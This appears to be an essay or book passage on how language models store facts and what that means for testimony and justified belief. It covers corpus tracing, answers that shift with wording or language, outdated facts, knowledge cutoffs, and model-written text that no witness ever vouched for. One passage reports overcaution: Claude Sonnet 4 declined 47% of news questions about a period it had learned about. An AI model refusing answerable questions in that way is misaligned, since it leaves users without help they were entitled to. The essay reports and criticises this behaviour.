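Developers can also search the corpus after the model has answered, without changing how the model is trained. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each. Because it uses a sorted index of the corpus, the search takes only about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

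In one example, a model stated that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the original web page and decide whether to trust it. Most chatbots don't offer this much, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as causes, citations or supporting evidence. The words "founded Saint Petersburg in 1712" might come from a page where the date is corrected later in the text. The model might also have learned the date from a page with different wording, which the tool would miss.

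*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of changed wording in computer code. Its system first searches for similar code and then compares the details, so it can recognize a passage even if the variables have been renamed. It too finds only candidate sources, and Gurioli and colleagues say that a match does not show that the model memorized the code.

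Finding what caused an answer requires a different method. Influence functions use the slopes of the loss to estimate how the answer would differ if the model had been trained without a given example. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally intensive for corpora of trillions of tokens. Even exact results would show almost no influence from any one of the thousands of pages about 1703.

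A chatbot that has fetched a web page may use it or ignore it and answer from its weights. Detecting which happened is easier than tracing an answer to a training document. Brink and colleagues trained probes to do this in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They built examples in which only the page or only the weights could supply the answer, and the best probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A probe like this could warn a user that the model had not used the page cited beside its answer. If the answer came from the weights, the probe would not identify the document behind it.

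Despite these limits, searching the corpus would help with the hotel chain's invented histories. Developers could look up each of the 300 dates and see which ones appear only on the chain's pages. If the model repeats one of those dates, the chain's pages are very probably the cause. If a date also appears elsewhere, developers would have to find out whether the other pages had copied it from the chain.

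## Contradictory facts in the weights and answers that change with the wording

Someone who believes that Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 will rely on that date whether a friend asks when the city was founded or how old it is. A language model computes each answer from the words of the question, so two questions with the same meaning can get different answers.

### One town in four questions

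So many pages give the date 1703 that a current model will nearly always get it right. The problem is easier to see with a small imaginary town, Veldansk. Suppose an English encyclopedia states, "Veldansk dates from 1731, when the merchant Ilya Sedov built a mill there," and several hotels date the town to 1750.

One user asks, "In what year did Veldansk come into existence?", which resembles the style of an encyclopedia. Another asks, "We're off to Veldansk for the weekend, how far back does the old town go?", which resembles a travel site. Suppose again that the network in effect estimates what kind of source it is dealing with. It treats the first question as 90% likely to belong with encyclopedias and the second as 20% likely, with travel sites making up the rest. If encyclopedias give 1731 with probability 0.99 and travel sites with probability 0.3, then

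P(1731 | formal question) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.92

P(1731 | chatty question) = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.44

If all the remaining probability goes to 1750, that becomes the likelier answer to the second question, although the weights are the same.

A third user asks, "Where did Ilya Sedov build a mill?" In any coherent set of probabilities, Bayes' theorem connects this question to the encyclopedia's sentence:

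P(Veldansk | Sedov) = P(Sedov | Veldansk) × P(Veldansk) / P(Sedov)

But the sentence names the town first, so training on it teaches the network to predict Sedov from Veldansk, not the reverse. The model may then name the merchant when asked about the town but fail to name the town when asked about the merchant.

A fourth user asks for the date in Russian. The town's name is in Cyrillic, so the question contains different tokens from the English page. The model can use what it learned from that page only if it connects the two spellings.

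### How often answers change

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that the language models of the time often completed paraphrases of the same statement with different answers. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

Evidence about newer models is mixed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and none of 104 statistical tests found a significant difference in overall performance. These tests could still miss individual facts that a model got right in one wording and wrong in the other.

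Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested individual facts in 16 open models by varying the wording, format, context and language of the questions. They also measured how much the network's internal state just before it answered differed between versions of a question. Among questions that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had answered correctly in their original form, it got 84% of the changed versions right for facts with a stable internal state and 66% for facts with an unstable one. Larger models were not always more stable. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78% to 81% while stability fell.

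A model's answer can change with the task as well as the wording. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports that models can give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it, then get it wrong in an account of his life.

Reversed questions cause more trouble than paraphrases. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?" They tested this with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey through Time*. The problem is much milder in recent models but has not disappeared. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could reproduce when given the original Wikipedia passage. When it reasoned before answering,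 the gap shrank from nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognize an answer they failed to produce.

Models also do worse when a question is in a different language from the text that contained the fact. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Kreeda Bharti was established, a fact from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. It gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi but often missed it in Hebrew. The wrong answers scattered around 1992, so they were not random guesses. Across five models, including GPT-5, Piratla and colleagues estimate that such scatter accounts for 90% to 95% of cases. If so, the models usually have the same answer available in both languages, but with lower confidence in one.

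Making a model's answers consistent does not always make them correct. With the usual randomness in its output, Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. With the randomness turned off, it answered 1986 every time.

### Confident answers that give way

A common test of a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even answers that agree every time can change when the prompt does. The open model Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when the researchers added misleading material to the prompt. In one case, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other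 AI agents in the conversation agreed on Palis.

A model can give the same answer thirty times and still have an alternative stored in its weights. Suppose that a model gives 1731 a probability of 0.95 and 1750 a probability of 0.05, which are odds of 19 to 1. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues sampled answers at a "temperature" of 0.7, a setting that favours likely answers. At that temperature the odds become 19^(1/0.7), or about 67 to 1, and the chance of getting 1731 thirty times in a row is about 64%. If a conversation about 1750 then makes that year 40 times as likely relative to 1731, 1750 becomes the more likely answer. Repeating the question measures the model's confidence only in the context in which it was asked.

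Xu and colleagues propose asking about related facts too. They built a set of 2,000 facts that do not change over time, each with about eight "neighbours", such as facts that it presupposes or implies. If *p* is the share of correct answers to the main question and *p₁* to *pₘ* are the shares for its *m* neighbours, the neighbour-consistency score is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A neighbour of Veldansk's founding date might be the fact that the town celebrated its 250th anniversary in 1981. A model that always gets the founding date right and gets each of eight neighbours right 90% of the time scores 0.9. If it instead gets six neighbours right every time and the other two only 10% of the time, it scores 0.56. A single neighbour that the model never gets right brings the score to zero, even if it always gets the others right.

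Xu and colleagues tested the score by taking questions that four open models had answered with perfect consistency and adding a single piece of interference. In the "peer" test, other agents either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong candidate. In the "source" test, similar material appeared in documents of varying authority. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly.

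| Model | Peer test, lowest-scoring 35% of facts | Peer test, highest 35% | Source test, lowest 35% | Source test, highest 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

These losses are much smaller than the one in the first experiment, so the fall to 33.8% should not be taken as typical. Facts with consistent neighbours had smaller losses in every model, but still had some. More opposition increased the losses, while one agent who gave the right answer noticeably reduced them. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually reduced them too, but asking it to reason step by step before answering sometimes made it more likely to adopt the opposing answer.

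It can be reasonable to change an answer when other people contradict it. If several people tell a traveller that Veldansk dates from 1750, she has a reason to reconsider and may be right to change her mind. It is harder to justify a model changing its answer after it has been given only true statements about something else, because these are no reason to doubt the original answer.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer whatever the surrounding text. The model scored 60.6% under pressure on facts it had just learned, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. They warn that the same training could make false claims harder to correct. A model that never changed its answer would resemble Quinn, who believes his friend Kevin whatever the evidence.

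### Disagreeing sources and divided storage

The two dates for Veldansk come from writers who disagreed, and a perfect memory of what they wrote would contain the same disagreement. A model can also contradict itself in ways that none of its sources did. Suppose that three guidebooks rank a mill, a church and a bridge by age, oldest first:

- **First book**: mill, church, bridge
- **Second book**: church, bridge, mill
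- **Third book**: bridge, mill, church

Two of the three books describe the mill as older than the church, two describe the church as older than the bridge, and two describe the bridge as older than the mill. Each book is consistent on its own, but a learner that followed the majority on each pair would end up with an impossible order.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found a similar effect in small models trained on an artificial language that could only express rankings of objects. Each corpus was written by fifteen simulated authors who were individually consistent but disagreed with one another. The trained models were inconsistent, and some broke more than 15% of the constraints of the form "if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C". Betz and Richardson suggest that pretraining combines the authors'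 judgements sentence by sentence, as in the guidebook example.

Reversal failures have a different origin, since they occur even when a fact has a single, correct source. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes them to the order of words in training rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

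A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may have stored the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts in one direction and tested them in the other. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. Methods that hide words and make the model fill them in scored much higher, reaching 86.4% for one model on the invented celebrities, but the score was zero if training never hid the first-named thing. The network's internal states for a fact and its reverse were no closer than the states for some other facts. This suggests that the model stores the two directions separately, although the tests would not detect every connection between them.

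A model can also store a fact in a way that makes it available in one language but not another. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. They removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, so the model could only have learned those facts from English. When the wrong options were plausible, most of the facts the model learned in English did not carry over to Persian. Facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over at all. The model had only 572 million parameters, so this does not contradict the finding that much larger models usually have the same answer available in both languages.

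These two kinds of inconsistency matter differently for testimony. If the encyclopedia and the hotels disagree, a careful reader has a reason to find out which is right. If a model can name Sedov when given Veldansk but not Veldansk when given Sedov, the failure is entirely in the model's learning and gives no reason to doubt the encyclopedia.

### No belief, several beliefs or a degree of belief

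One response is that a model whose answer depends on the wording has no belief about the date. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard gives this some support, since it requires the same verdict across rewordings. The response is plausible when the question is about an obscure village and the model gives a different date with every small change in wording. But failing on one wording doesn't always mean the model lacks a belief, because people also fail to recall things they know.

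Another possibility is that the model has fragmented beliefs. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis wrote that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true, but Lewis said his beliefs were divided into consistent fragments that guided him in different situations. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) similarly holds that a person can be in separate belief states that explain what she does in different contexts. On this view, the model believes 1731 when answering encyclopedic questions and 1750 when answering travel questions.

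Fragmentation also fits the reversal results. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, who have developed the idea further, point out that someone may be unable to name an English word ending in "mt" but easily confirm that "dreamt" is one. The information is available for one task but not the other. Similarly, a model may recognize a reversed answer in a multiple-choice test but fail to produce it.

When Lewis noticed the conflict, he changed his mind and concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest. A model can detect a conflict if both of its answers appear in the same conversation, but doing so does not change its weights, so the next user may get either date.

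If the beliefs are fragmented, their justification may be too. The encyclopedia could give good support to the model's belief in 1731, while only the hotels' advertisements support its belief in 1750. We would then have to ask whether the model is justified in a given context rather than overall.

A third view is that the model has a single degree of belief, which its answers express unevenly. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes a way to measure this. Ask the model whether a claim is true, and compare the probability that it agrees with the probability that it disagrees, ignoring all other replies:

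degree of belief = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If the model affirms with probability 0.60 that Veldansk dates from 1731, denies it with probability 0.05 and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief on this measure is 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. But a wording that changes the ratio of affirmations to denials gives a different figure, so we would still need a reason to treat one figure, or some average, as what the model really believes.

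The findings on language suggest when this view is reasonable. If a model's odds for 1731 over 1750 are 19 to 1 in English and only the square root of that in Russian, the probability of 1731 falls from 95% to 81%. Individual answers in Russian will be wrong more often, but the most common answer will still be 1731, which looks like one opinion held with less confidence. In the example with formal and chatty questions, the most common answer changed, which looks more like two opinions. Researchers can distinguish the cases by asking each version of the question many times and comparing the most common answers.

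### Disagreement the model cannot detect

Suppose a model answers 1731 to a formally worded question, but its weights would produce 1750 in another context. If a person remembered both dates, the second could be a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the first. It's less clear that a stored contradiction can defeat a model's belief if the model can't detect it.

Lackey distinguishes the doubts a hearer has from the doubts she ought to have, given her evidence. A model can answer without having any doubt. Whether it ought to doubt its answer depends on whether the contradictory claim stored in its weights counts as evidence it has. If the model can't reach that claim while answering, the claim probably doesn't count.

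Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) offers a more definite test by adding a condition to reliabilism. A belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. A base model that completes one sentence has no such process. A chatbot that reasons before it answers may have one, since it can ask itself the question in several ways and compare the answers. Piratla and colleagues did something like this for their models by adding five translations to each question. The share of cases that GPT-5 got right in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8%. If such a check would have made the model withdraw 1731, then on Goldman's condition the belief was unjustified, even though the model never noticed the conflict.

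Some stored alternatives are too weak to matter. A few pages giving 1712 for Saint Petersburg would not defeat a belief that thousands of good sources support.

Undetected disagreement can also count against a model without being a defeater. Suppose two wordings of the same questions get different answers 20% of the time, and each question has one right answer. When the answers differ, at most one is right, so average accuracy across the two wordings cannot exceed 90%. For a reliabilist, this limits how well justified the model's answers can be, whether or not the model has any sign of the problem. A user who asks twice and gets two different dates has a sign of the problem, and should not rely on either date without checking.

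### Training a model on its own answers

To make their models more coherent, Betz and Richardson trained them on text the models had written. At each of 300 steps, a model wrote passages starting from claims it strongly believed. The researchers kept sentences from the passages it was most confident in, hid the words that stated the order, and trained the model to fill them in. They also mixed in some of the original corpus. The models became clearly more coherent by most measures and broke the rule about A, B and C less often. Betz and Richardson compare this to a person who works out what follows from her firmest beliefs and adjusts the others to fit.

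The researchers then introduced a statement that contradicted something all fifteen authors had agreed on. When the models included it in the text they generated for their own training, they came to believe it fully, adjusted related beliefs, and stayed roughly as coherent as before. When the researchers stopped the self-training and just trained the models on the new statement, the models accepted it but became badly incoherent.

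This result about consistency is impressive, but it also shows that consistency is not enough for truth. The models were about as coherent after accepting the new statement as they had been while rejecting it, and the statement and its denial cannot both be true. If we swapped "before" and "after" throughout a corpus in the artificial language, the same training could produce an equally coherent model that was wrong about everything the first model got right. Agreement between independent witnesses can be evidence of truth, but a model's own output is not independent evidence for what the model has already learned.

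Training for consistency in real languages also shows that the most accurate model may not be the most consistent. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training on correct answers raised accuracy most on questions like those in training, but another method produced more consistent answers. The method that did best on consistency did not keep its gains when the model answered in its own words.

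For Veldansk, self-training might settle on either the encyclopedia's date or the hotels', depending on which one the model initially assigned a higher probability. If it settled on 1750, the model would give the wrong date however the question was worded, and a user could no longer discover the problem by asking again in different words.

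## Testimony that has gone out of date

A guidebook printed in 1985 that calls Peter the Great's city Leningrad was right at the time, because the city had that name from 1924 to 1991. A hotel's web page that dates the city's founding to 1712 was already wrong when it was posted. Anyone who relies on either today will form a false belief, but only the hotel made a mistake. That mistake is a reason to doubt the hotel's other claims about history, but the guidebook's account of the fortress is no less reliable because the city was later renamed.

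A present-tense sentence such as "the city's name is Leningrad" has an unstated date. The guidebook's claim is still true of 1985, when the city was called Leningrad. The date qualifies the claim much as "in the story" qualifies a statement about a novel's events, and a learner who leaves out the date can form a false belief from a true report.

Agreement between independent witnesses doesn't protect against out-of-date testimony. Thousands of careful people independently wrote that the city's name was Leningrad, and they agreed because it was true at the time.

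### Why older facts have a head start

Suppose Anna Orlova was mayor of the imaginary town of Veldansk for seven and a half years, and Boris Lebedev replaced her six months before a model's knowledge cutoff. Each month about 100 new pages name the current mayor, and Lebedev's election produced 400 more. Only three pages in ten include a date.

| Pages in the corpus | Name Orlova | Name Lebedev | Share for Lebedev |
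|---|---|---|---|
| No date in the text | 6,300 | 700 | 10% |
| Dated before the handover | 2,690 | 0 | 0% |
| Dated after the handover | 10 | 300 | 97% |
| All | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

If the pages are otherwise similar, frequency matching leads the model to give Lebedev a probability of 10% after undated text and 97% after text with a recent date. The same model can therefore name the old mayor when asked a plain question and the new one when the question mentions the month. At 100 pages a month, Lebedev would need another 80 months in office to match the old mayor's page count, and he may have a successor by then. A person can change her mind after reading one report of the election, but pretraining gives that report no special weight.

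Models sometimes store the newer fact but prefer the older one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach, and tested four base models with up to eight billion parameters. To exclude cases where a model hadn't learned the newer fact, they kept only the handovers for which it gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, depending on the model, the model preferred the older name when the question had no date and the newer name when it had one. The rate was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%.

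Putting a short date before the question fixed 61% to 81% of these conflicts. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact fixed only 15% to 42%, which suggests that the models had trouble identifying which name was current. These conflicts were still a small part of the problem. The models preferred the older name in more than half of all handovers, and a date usually did not help. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the models prefer older facts because those facts appear more often in the corpus, but this is a hypothesis, since they did not count appearances.

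A much larger effect appeared when one event changed thousands of facts at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various places were in. At least 20 models had learned about the reform, in the sense that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. Yet when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, six of the 20 answered every question correctly.

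Some of the old answers may have been reasonable, because the questions named districts that the reform had abolished, and a model could interpret such questions as being about the old map. When the questions used post-reform names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so the abolished names do not explain its mistakes.

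### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a cutoff date for each model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that this date can be misleading, because a model's knowledge of a source may not be current up to that day. The paper introduced the idea of an *effective* cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge. The effective cutoff can differ from one source to another within the same model.

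"Dated Data" (Cheng et al., 2024) estimates a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia using monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. It calculates the model's perplexity on every version. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity, which is the month whose text the model predicts best. For three models trained on The Pile, this was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019, although its training corpus included a copy from 2023.

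The difference came from the training text. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's corpus were versions from before 2023, because a new web crawl picks up many old copies of pages on other sites. Removing duplicates did not solve this, since two slightly different versions of an article can both survive. It could even make the problem worse, because some repeats were deliberate. The Pile included its Wikipedia copy three times, and a model trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

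More recent studies test models on dated events instead. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They define a model's measured cutoff as the first month in which accuracy reaches its later, lower level.

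| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Measured cutoff | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | News |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | News |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Partial drop in February 2023, sharp drop in December 2024 | News |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Finance |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Finance |
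| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Finance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Finance |

The newer models match their stated dates better, but the two sets of questions are too different to show that models in general have improved. Where the newer models don't match, their knowledge extends past the stated date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warned that it can do so by a few months. A single cutoff month also doesn't show how gradually accuracy declines. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its measured cutoff. The measured cutoff also varied by subject, from March 2026 for movements of whole markets to August 2026 for economic policy.

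Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the measured date. A model may also claim to know about periods after its knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on questions about the period after the second quarter of 2021, but the model still claimed to know the answers for dates up to early 2023. For GPT-5, the claims and the knowledge ended in the same quarter.

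### What a model represents about time

A model could handle old reports better if it represented when each claim was true, or at least what year it is now. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured what year models take it to be in two ways. First, they gave a model sentence openings for different years, such as "In 1960 there", and checked whether it favoured a past-tense verb next. The first year for which it no longer favours the past tense is, in effect, its present. They also prompted the model to state the current year.

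Across 13 base models, the year implied by verb tense was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The Wikipedia method missed by 2.7 years for the same models, but part of that gap is by design, because the method looks for the version of a page that a model has learned best, not the newest page in its training data. The year a model gives when asked comes from post-training. Before post-training, one small OLMo 2 model gave years that varied widely with the prompt, and afterwards it always answered 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the post-training data, it answered 2223.

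The year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply differed when van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move a model to a chosen year. They told a version of the model, trained to expect such a notice, that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. It repeated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore give the year as 2058 and still write about 2040 in the future tense. Further training on text with shifted years moved the tense year to the target in one case out of eight. Editing the weights directly could move either year but left the other almost unchanged.

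Models may also keep some trace of the order in which they learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in six stages. Its average internal states for each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training, and the model could use this information when asked about the order. This might help with Veldansk if developers trained on documents in order of publication, because the model could then favour the mayor it learned about last. If they shuffle the documents, the order of learning doesn't indicate which mayor came later.

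Developers could instead put a date on each training document. A similar experiment with places suggests that the benefit might be modest. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) labelled news articles with their web address, country and continent, and asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census. When the prompt named the country, a model trained with the labels gave the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without them.

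### Coming back from a year away

Imagine a scientist who is told that Orlova is mayor, then spends a year at an Antarctic station with no news. When she comes home, she has a reason to doubt what she believes about the world, even before she hears of any particular change. This is an unusual defeater because it casts no doubt on the people who told her these things. They vouched for how things stood when they spoke. Her belief that Orlova is still mayor also depends on her own assumption that nothing has changed since, and her absence weakens only that assumption.

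How much she should doubt depends on the belief. If something changes on average once every *T* years, and a change is equally likely at any time, the probability that it has not changed after *t* years is

P(unchanged) = e^(−t/T)

| Belief | Average time between changes | Unchanged after one year | Unchanged after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Petersburg's founding date | Never changes | 100% | 100% |
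| Saint Petersburg's name | 108 years | 99% | 97% |
| A town's mayor | 8 years | 88% | 69% |
| A football club's coach | 2 years | 61% | 22% |
| The price of a loaf | 3 months | 2% | Almost 0% |

The table's rate for name changes is based on the city's three changes in 323 years, and the other rates are invented. Real changes often follow a schedule, so if Veldansk held an election while the scientist was away, she should be less sure who the mayor is than the table suggests. She has no new reason to doubt the date 1703.

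A model is in a similar position after its training ends. Reynolds points out that later changes in the world can't affect the model's output unless something current, such as a search result, introduces them. To have the scientist's defeater, the model would need to know today's date, roughly when its information ends, and which kinds of fact change. It can learn from its corpus that mayors change and founding dates do not. Developers can supply today's date, but it is harder to establish when the model's information ends, because models misreport their cutoffs and the real ones vary by subject.

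A model that knows it is a chatbot has some reason to doubt that its information is current, even if it doesn't know today's date, because people use chatbots for months or years after training. In Lackey's terms, this may be a doubt the model ought to have, even if it never considers the possibility.

A model can also give an outdated answer when, unlike the scientist, it has the new information. Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. With reasoning switched off, ten of 12 models that knew about the Vietnamese reform still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

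The date worked better in the question than in the system prompt. When the question began with "as of" and the month, and reasoning was switched on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may indicate the current date, while a date in the question narrows down what the user is asking. If so, success with dated questions is weaker evidence of a defeater than it looks, because a model can answer a question about October correctly without coming to doubt anything it believed about June.

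Including the date in a question can also lead a model to change an answer that is still correct. Some Vietnamese places stayed in the same province, so the answers about them should not have changed. When the question included the date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some of them in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points. The models seem to have treated changes elsewhere as a sign that these places had changed province too.

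Training a model to warn with every answer that its information may be out of date is the wrong policy, as it would be for the scientist. The warning would suggest a doubt about the founding date that nobody has, and if it came with every answer, it would not help users choose which ones to check. Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. In the news test, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about events between its two drops, although it had learned a good deal about that period.

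Hedging only the facts that may change would be better, but the model has to recognize which ones those are. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed medical attention. The model applied older, less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that the level was now the European Union's limit under rules from February 2024, or warn that its information might be old. Nothing in the question mentions time, and a reader could easily take the answer as settled medical knowledge.

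When a fact can change, a model could give the claim with its date, as in "Anna Orlova was mayor of Veldansk in the spring of 2025". The dated claim is what the writers vouched for, and it remains true after Lebedev takes over. The date also lets the user judge how likely a change is, or look up the current mayor. But the model can give a date only if it has learned one, and in the example 7,000 of the 10,000 pages had none.

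## Model-written text with no original witness

A chatbot can produce a sentence about Veldansk that nobody has ever had grounds for. If a website publishes the sentence, it can enter a later model's corpus, where it looks like any other report. This differs from an outdated web page that still names Anna Orlova as mayor of Veldansk, which somebody once had good grounds for writing.

### Where a chain of reports has to begin

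Testimony often passes through several people. A guide who tells a visitor that Ilya Sedov built a mill in 1731 may have read it in a book whose author found it in a letter. Philosophers have traditionally held that such a chain can give knowledge only if it starts with someone who knew the fact by some means other than testimony. An older entry on testimony in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires "a speaker who knows directly by, say, perception". Memory is similar, since nobody can remember what she never knew.

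Many philosophers go further and require every speaker in the chain to know the claim. Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher is a counterexample, because her pupils learn something from her that she doesn't believe. In another of Lackey's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an optometrist wrongly warns Persia that her eyes will be unreliable. She ignores him, sees a badger and tells Fred, who hasn't heard about the warning. Fred seems to learn that there was a badger, although the warning prevents Persia from knowing it.

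Neither case refutes the weaker requirement that somebody at the start had access to the fact without relying on testimony. The biologists whose work the teacher's textbook reports had fossil evidence, and Persia did see a badger. In this broad sense, an original witness is anyone who saw, measured, calculated or proved the thing reported.

A hearer can still be justified in believing a claim that had no witness. If a normally reliable tour guide makes up a date, a visitor has the same reasons to believe it as she has to believe the dates he hasn't made up. But she doesn't know it, even if the date happens to be right.

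### An invented date becomes a source

Suppose Veldansk has a stone bridge, and no document in a chatbot's training text gives the year it was built. A travel writer asks the chatbot for the year. It answers 1794 because it has learned what answers to such questions look like, and she puts the date on her website.

A web crawler copies the page, and it passes the developers' filters, which check its language and form. A later model trains on the page and learns to give 1794 because it has no other source for the bridge. The date is no longer a guess in the ordinary sense, since the model took it from a document. A tool that searches the corpus for matching text would find the travel page and show it to the user.

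The writer may have copied the date accurately, and training may have preserved it. On Tyler Burge's account, testimony and memory can carry support from one person or time to another, but this date had no support to begin with.

People also invent dates, as the hotel chain did for its 300 towns, but the chain's staff knew they were inventing them and could admit it. In the case of the bridge, the travel writer is sincere, and nobody knows the date was made up. If an archivist later finds the mason's bill, dated 1788, the archivist's article will trace back to a witness. Even if the bill had been dated 1794, the travel page would have been right only by luck.

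### Machine text that has a witness or a check

A model may instead summarize the archivist's article and give the date as 1788. The archivist's discovery still supports the date, but the reader also relies on the model to report it accurately. A model asked to expand the archivist's paragraph into a page might keep the date and add, with no source, that the mason came from Riga. One document can therefore contain some claims that had a witness and others that didn't, but the label "machine-written" usually describes the whole document.

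Developers also generate training text on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents a framework for producing synthetic data, cites work on rephrasing web pages for training and a 2026 guide to "generating trillions of the finest tokens". Rephrased text can still convey the original witnesses' testimony if the rephrasing adds nothing. The paper also cites collections of synthetic personas, invented people whose characteristics follow real-world distributions. The proportion of nurses in such a collection could come from a census, but the details of any individual nurse have no original witness.

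A check can support some claims that have no witness. If a model writes a new proof and a proof-checking program accepts it, the theorem has support even if nobody knew it before, and anyone can run the check again. Running a program can show that it sorts a particular list correctly. If a model suggests that a certain paint resists salt water and a laboratory tests it, the people who ran the test are witnesses to the result, and their report is ordinary testimony.

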